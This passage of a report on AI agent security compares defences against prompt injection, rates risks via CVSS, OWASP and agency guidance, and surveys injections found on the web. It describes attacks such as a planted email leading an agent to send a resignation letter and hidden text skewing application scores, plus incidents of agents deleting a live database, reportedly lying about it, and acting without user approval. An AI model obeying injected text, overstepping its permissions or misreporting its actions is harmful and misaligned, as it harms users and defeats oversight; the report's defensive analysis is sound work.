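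Agents with the other pairs can do harm too. Replit's agent had B and C, and deleted a live database without reading any hostile text. An agent that only reads strangers' mail and private files can still give its user a false summary. The rule reduces the worst consequences of prompt injection, but Meta acknowledges that it does not cover an agent's own mistakes or less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an answer. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and notes that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

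### Security, usefulness and effort

Both designs let the email assistant write to known contacts but require approval before it writes to anyone else. They differ in how they handle an attack that uses a trusted contact.

In the planted-email attack that OpenAI found on Atlas, the agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing an out-of-office reply. The chief executive would be on any list of trusted recipients, so an assistant that followed the Rule of Two by restricting recipients could still have sent the letter unless a person checked each draft. Under CaMeL, the planning model would have written a program for an out-of-office reply before any model read the planted email, with no step for writing to the chief executive.

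CaMeL therefore offers stronger security where it fits the task, and it can let one agent have all three properties in Meta's rule in the same session. It also requires the developer to build an interpreter, write policies and accept more failed tasks. Meta's rule takes far less effort. A team can apply it before building anything, and an ordinary user can apply it when deciding which accounts to connect. But Meta illustrates it only with hypothetical agents and gives no measurements of how much harm it prevents or how many tasks it rules out.

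Tests from 2026 include some designs that fall between the two. Progent restricts the agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request, but does not separate planning from reading. In Ma and colleagues' test on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4% without a defence, and Progent reduced completed tasks by at most 7 percentage points. ROPE, which tracks where sensitive values come from, caused a similarly small drop in completed tasks. Several of AutoDojo's developers also designed ROPE, so that result needs independent confirmation.

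Two other studies from 2026 are less encouraging. Strict tracking of data stopped all of Choi and colleagues' forged-data attacks, but the agent then failed most of its tasks. Nguyen and colleagues tested Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL on command-line agents with five models, using 200 combinations of attack and task for each defence. Neither produced a measurable improvement, but a defence built into the model did. Nguyen and colleagues limit this conclusion to their own adaptations, which did not include CaMeL's isolated model or its full interpreter.

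The type of tool may explain some of the difference. Software can check a call to send an email by looking at the recipient. A command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so applying a policy requires interpreting the command itself. For coding agents, a sandbox may therefore be a more practical way to contain a model that follows injected instructions.

### What companies adopted by 2026

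None of the vendors' accounts cited here describes a commercial agent built on CaMeL. Companies instead combined individual limits with training and detection. GitHub came closest to a complete design with its March 2026 system for automated agents. The system's separate check on each proposed change resembles CaMeL's check before each tool call, but the system did not yet have an equivalent of CaMeL's tags.

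Other companies removed specific capabilities from their agents. Anthropic's web fetch tool restricts URLs composed by the model, as Meta proposed for its travel assistant. OpenAI's logged-out mode for Atlas corresponds to keeping Meta's properties A and C.

Anthropic's auto mode relies more on models to judge text and actions. Its action classifier serves some of the same purposes as CaMeL's policies, without anyone having to write them in advance. But the classifier can be wrong, as Rehberger's attack on Claude Code showed, while CaMeL's interpreter applies its rules the same way every time. Auto mode suits the general-purpose agents that customers buy, and a design that fails on open-ended requests would be hard to sell to them.

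In August 2026, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* advised companies that a valid credential does not by itself show which actions an agent may take. It said security teams should also check on whose behalf the agent is acting and keep its tasks within permitted bounds. Invariant Labs had exploited the lack of such checks in GitHub's connector in May 2025. The guide advises customers and does not show that OpenAI's own products enforce these limits.

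## How security agencies, standards bodies and attack data rated the risk

No defence tested so far stops every injection, so a company that deploys an agent must decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Security agencies and the standards group OWASP published advice on this in late 2025 and 2026, and the agencies advised companies to keep agents away from sensitive work. Researchers who searched the public web for attempted attacks in the same period found mostly pranks and crude experiments.

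### One email agent, rated twice

A risk rating combines the chance that an attack succeeds with the harm it would do. The harm depends on what the agent can reach, whether anyone can undo the result and how soon someone notices. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries similarly advise organisations to classify each of an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly.

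An assistant that summarises an employee's mail could have two versions, one that can only read the mailbox and answer the employee, and one that can also send messages.

| | Read-only | Can also send mail |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model follows a hostile email | Same | Same |
| Data within reach | The whole mailbox | The whole mailbox |
| Worst likely result | A false or incomplete summary | Private mail sent to the attacker, or fraud in the employee's name |
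| Reversibility | Good, if the employee checks the original mail before acting | Poor, because nobody can make a stranger forget what they have read |
| Detection | Difficult, because the summary looks normal | Possible from the mail server's records, usually too late |
| Rating | Low to moderate | High |

The lower rating holds only if the read-only version has no other way to send data out. EchoLeak, for example, got data out of an assistant that could not send email.

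Suppose that a hostile email takes control of either version once in ten years, that a false summary costs the company $500 and that a leak costs $200,000. The expected loss is $50 a year for the read-only version and $20,000 a year for the version that can send. A model that resists nine in ten of these attacks would reduce the second figure to $2,000. Removing the ability to send would reduce it to $50 with the same model.

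AI agents can also take irreversible actions when no attacker is involved. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that booked classes at an Australian gym further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and could not undo the change.

Early detection can lower a risk rating. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends logging an agent's tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may give a warning. Logging works less well against an attacker who has practised on their own copy of the product.

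### What a CVSS score captures

CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws, measures severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the person scoring a flaw rates it on eight metrics. Four cover where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, whether it requires an account and whether a victim must take part. Another covers whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, and the other three cover the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A fixed formula then produces the score.

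CVSS scores the two versions of the email assistant differently because an attacker could achieve more with one than with the other. In both cases, anyone can send the hostile email over the internet without an account, and the employee takes part by asking the assistant a question. If the assistant can only read, the email can distort a summary, a small loss of integrity, and the score is 4.3. If it can also send mail, the attacker can cause a complete loss of confidentiality as well, and the score is 7.1.

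The scores also depend on judgement. Someone who decides that a user asking an ordinary question is not taking part in the attack would score the two versions 5.3 and 8.2. Official bodies disagreed by a similar margin over EchoLeak, scoring it 9.3 and 7.5.

CVSS barely accounts for likelihood. Its closest metric is attack complexity, which can only be low or high. Choosing "high" lowers the 7.1 score to 5.9, whether the injection works half the time or once in a thousand attempts. Companies often use CVSS to decide what to fix first, even though it was never a measure of risk. For an agent, the success rate can matter as much as the damage.

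The system works best for a chain of faults in one product. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a 2026 flaw in Cursor (CVE-2026-22708). An attacker could alter the environment where the agent ran commands, so that a harmless command on the approved list delivered the attacker's code. The approved list made the attack easier because Cursor ran those commands without asking. A vendor can repair a fault like this, and customers can learn from the public record which versions to replace.

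The weakness in language models that allows prompt injection has no version number and no patch. Invariant Labs' attack through GitHub's connector, for example, did not depend on faulty code. Assigning the weakness a CVE number in every product would create hundreds of records that nobody could close, but assigning one only when a researcher finds a working attack makes an untested agent look safer than a well-tested one.

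The risk also changes with each customer's settings. CVSS lets customers adjust a score for their own systems, but they would have to readjust it whenever an employee connected another account. OWASP has a separate project, AIVSS, for scoring vulnerabilities in AI systems.

### OWASP's ten risks for agents

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list took more than a year and drew on over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies (OWASP, 2025). A review board that included members from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute then evaluated it. According to Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the board also included staff from Microsoft, AWS and the security company Zenity.

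Neither announcement gives a frequency or a cost for any of the ten risks, so the list is better read as expert judgement illustrated by incidents than as a ranking by measured harm. Several of the companies that contributed to or endorsed the list sell products meant to protect against these risks.

Most entries come with an example, and four of the examples are cases described earlier.

| OWASP entry | Meaning | OWASP's example | Another way to classify the example |
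|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hostile text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak | A failure to control where data can go |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Amazon Q | Supply-chain compromise, since the attacker got code into an official release |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Outside tools, prompts or connections bring in malicious logic | The GitHub connector | Prompt injection, since the connector was genuine and a stranger wrote the text |
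| Rogue agents | The agent departs from its intended purpose | Replit | Tool misuse without an attacker |

These overlaps do little harm when a developer uses the list to review a design. A developer who considered Amazon Q under two entries would see that it needed both a build token with fewer permissions and a limit on what the agent can delete. They matter more when someone counts incidents, because two companies could file the same attack under different entries and report different trends.

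OWASP's examples are also unreliable accounts of real incidents. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the project's leaders, says the agent deleted "Replit's production database" and cites Replit's chief executive for the claim that the agent lied. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin's project, and Lemkin made the complaint about false reports. In the slides' variation on EchoLeak, Copilot emails attachments to an outsider, which it could not do in the actual attack.

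*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a later academic review, avoids double counting. It extracted 284 attacks from 98 sources and assigned each to one of eight classes according to its decisive cause. The GitHub attack would probably count as prompt injection and the Amazon Q attack as a supply-chain attack. Hostile instructions in an email and in a web page count as the same attack if they exploit the same confusion between instructions and data. Attacks on tools and their interfaces formed the largest class, while prompt injection appeared in the most papers. These are counts of published attacks, so they reflect what researchers chose to study.

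### The June 2026 report and its incidents

In June 2026 OWASP updated a companion report on the state of agent security. According to Help Net Security, the 2025 edition had listed plausible threats, whereas the new one linked nearly every category to CVEs, vendor notices or reported breaches. Its examples included postmark-mcp, Replit, the March attack on LiteLLM, and CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in widely used MCP software that let attackers run code and had a CVSS score of 9.6.

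Most of the new attack data came from coding agents, which made up 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracked. The projects with the most security notices were the workflow tool n8n with 57, Claude Code with 22 and AutoGPT with 15. A high count can mean that a product has many flaws, or that many people examine it and its maker publishes what they find. Seven of the projects released updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours, so a security team that reviews each version before installing it could not keep up.

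OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories. Help Net Security went further, stating in a headline that prompt injection drives most failures in production, but OWASP's figure counts overlapping categories, not incidents. Prompt injection played no part in the Drift theft, postmark-mcp or the LiteLLM compromise, which are among the best-documented cases of actual harm.

The article also blames the LiteLLM attack on hackerbot-claw, which it describes as a bot that works without human direction after launch. Other investigators attributed the attack to the group TeamPCP. Linking threats to real incidents is more useful than listing plausible threats, but the basic facts of some incidents remain in dispute.

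OWASP's strongest argument is that the team that handles an agent's mistakes and the team that defends it against attacks should work together. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a database with no attacker present, but an attacker who took control of it could have used the same permissions. Restricting the agent's access to live data would reduce both risks.

### The NCSC: a risk to manage, with no complete fix

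The NCSC published its comparison of prompt injection and SQL injection on 8 December 2025, two days before OWASP's announcement. In it, David C doubts that prompt injection can be fully fixed, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, and advises developers to make attacks less likely and less damaging. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for it.

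For impact, he proposes the simple worst-case assumption that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. The email assistant that can send mail is then equivalent to a stranger signed in to the employee's mailbox. This estimate is pessimistic, since many injections fail and a successful one may achieve less than the attacker wanted. But it doesn't require the company to predict how well a model will resist attacks that nobody has invented yet.

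Restricting tools does not help when the model's answer itself does the harm. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One application contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The model can give the wrong score without using any tools. The recruiter could have a person read the applications, but that would remove much of the reason for using the model.

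He advises buyers to be wary of any product whose maker claims it can stop prompt injection. Blocking known phrases is a particularly weak defence because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Google's security staff reached a similar view in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), which describes the problem as one that needs continuing work rather than a one-time fix.

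A complete fix is arguably too high a standard, since banks operate with some fraud and email providers let some spam through. Opus 5's results suggest that training can make known kinds of injection rare. David C's argument doesn't require a complete fix, since he asks companies to compare the remaining risk with what they can tolerate. The practical disagreement is over whether a low measured rate justifies giving an agent more access, which for him also depends on the worst case.

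### The joint guidance of May 2026

On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from two US agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency, and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

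That limit would exclude many products already on sale. An assistant that reads an employee's whole mailbox handles sensitive data, and a coding agent with a company's access keys can reach critical systems. The agencies also recommend increasing an agent's access in stages as experience grows, which suggests they expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk work eventually. They do not specify what evidence would justify this.

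One of their invented scenarios shows why attacks are hard to detect. A company gives a purchasing agent access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The records show a trusted agent doing its usual kind of work, so nobody raises an alarm.

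Several recommendations follow from cases like this:

- The system's designers or operators, and never the agent itself, should decide which actions need human approval.
- A person should approve actions that are costly to get wrong, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network.
- Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or edit the logs of what they did.
- Software should check permission for each request, because a permission granted at the start may no longer be appropriate.

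The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security programmes, using established rules such as least privilege. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

The document contains dozens of recommendations but does not rank them or estimate how much each reduces the risk. Some of the recommended safeguards, such as injection filters and a second agent that checks the first, have failed in tests. The agencies claim only that input controls can partly reduce common risks. Better evidence is often missing. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 links between an attack and a safeguard in the literature, but researchers had directly tested only 278 of them (42%).

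The agencies acknowledge this gap, describing current tests of agent security as sensitive to small changes in wording, variable between scenarios and only partly representative of real use. Until testing improves, they advise organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They therefore base their rating mainly on what agents could do and on the limits of current tests, with little data on how often attacks occur.

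### What searches of the web found

Google looked for real attacks in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Its researchers searched for common injection phrases, used Gemini to assess whether each match was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Many of the first matches came from articles and research papers that explained prompt injection.

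Most of the genuine injections were not attempts at theft. Some were jokes meant to change the tone of visiting AI assistants, and others were meant to add useful context to summaries. Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over competitors. One site had an injection meant to lure agents to a page that never finished loading, to waste their time and computing power.

Google classed attempts to steal data or destroy files as malicious. These were few and mostly crude. One was an instruction to delete everything on the user's computer, which Google considered unlikely to work. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

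The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the category could have grown from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Three months is also too short to establish a trend. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own examples from live websites in the same week.

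*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) gives the counts that Google left out. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts searched. Two other sources, which scan internet-connected computers directly, brought the total to about 15,400 injections.

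54 templates accounted for 95% of these injections. The most common was an instruction for the model to return random numbers. About 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor was a bot and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. In the archive, four in five injections came from the site's own operator. About 70% of all injections were in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

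The researchers then tested the injections on 13 models that had to summarise web pages. In 5,200 trials, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

At this rate, an agent that read 100 random pages a day, 250 days a year, would meet one of these injections about once in five years, and would probably ignore it. But agents do not read random pages, and an attacker targeting a particular victim would choose a page, message or file that the victim's agent was likely to open.

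### What attack data cannot see

Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. It contains no private email, workplace chats, shared documents or support tickets, the channels used in EchoLeak, the Cursor attack through Slack and the Supabase demonstration. A website can also show hostile text only to visitors it recognises as AI agents, so an archive's crawler might never receive it.

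Both searches began with known phrases, so they could find only attacks that used familiar wording. Such searches are best at finding careless attackers, and either one would probably have missed EchoLeak's email, whose text never mentioned an AI.

Finding an injection doesn't show whether it harmed anyone. Researchers would need the agent's records to know that, and those belong to the vendor or the customer. The absence of known victims is therefore weak evidence that no one was harmed, unless the vendor has checked its logs.

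Mandatory incident reporting may eventually fill part of this gap. Help Net Security lists a four-hour deadline for major incidents under DORA, the European Union's rules for financial companies, and a 24-hour early warning under NIS2, which covers essential services. These reports would help measure the risk only if regulators recorded whether an agent was involved and published the totals.

### Overstated risk or delayed exploitation?

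One reason to think experts overstated the risk is that there were few victims. Researchers demonstrated prompt injection against nearly every major agent in 2025, yet the largest documented loss, from Drift, came from stolen tokens. Most injections on the public web were jokes, advertising or attempts to keep bots away. Many of the strongest warnings came from companies that sell protection. On this view, criminals ignored prompt injection because stolen passwords and malicious packages worked better.

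The opposing argument is that attackers had not yet begun to exploit prompt injection widely. David C points out that people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few of those sites had protection. A decade of breaches then led to safer defaults. He warns that prompt injection could follow the same path as companies add language models to most of their software. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, so the low attack numbers of 2025 would fit the early part of such a delay.

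Google attributes the delay to attackers weighing effort against reward. Injections used to be difficult, and compromised systems often failed to carry out the harmful action. But more capable agents are more valuable targets, and attackers can use agents of their own to reduce the effort. Google therefore expected more attacks and more sophisticated ones.

In February 2026, a bot called hackerbot-claw exploited faulty settings in the automated build systems of open-source projects, according to Help Net Security. The attack is evidence that criminals were automating their work, but not that they had turned to prompt injection, because the faulty settings were ordinary configuration errors.

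The argument that attacks are only delayed is hard to disprove, because its supporters can say of any quiet year that it was still too early. It would be stronger if later scans of ordinary websites found the theft methods that researchers published in 2025, or if vendors began to confirm injections with real victims. If agents with broad access spread for several more years and vendors who searched their logs still found few attacks, the argument would be harder to defend.

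On the evidence up to mid-2026, claims that criminals were already using prompt injection widely were exaggerated, but the agencies' advice does not depend on them. A company that lets an agent send mail or delete records has to consider how much damage one successful attack would do, and a low number of past attacks does not reduce that damage. The attack data is more useful for setting priorities. In 2025, a company with a limited budget had better reason to secure its access tokens and software updates first.
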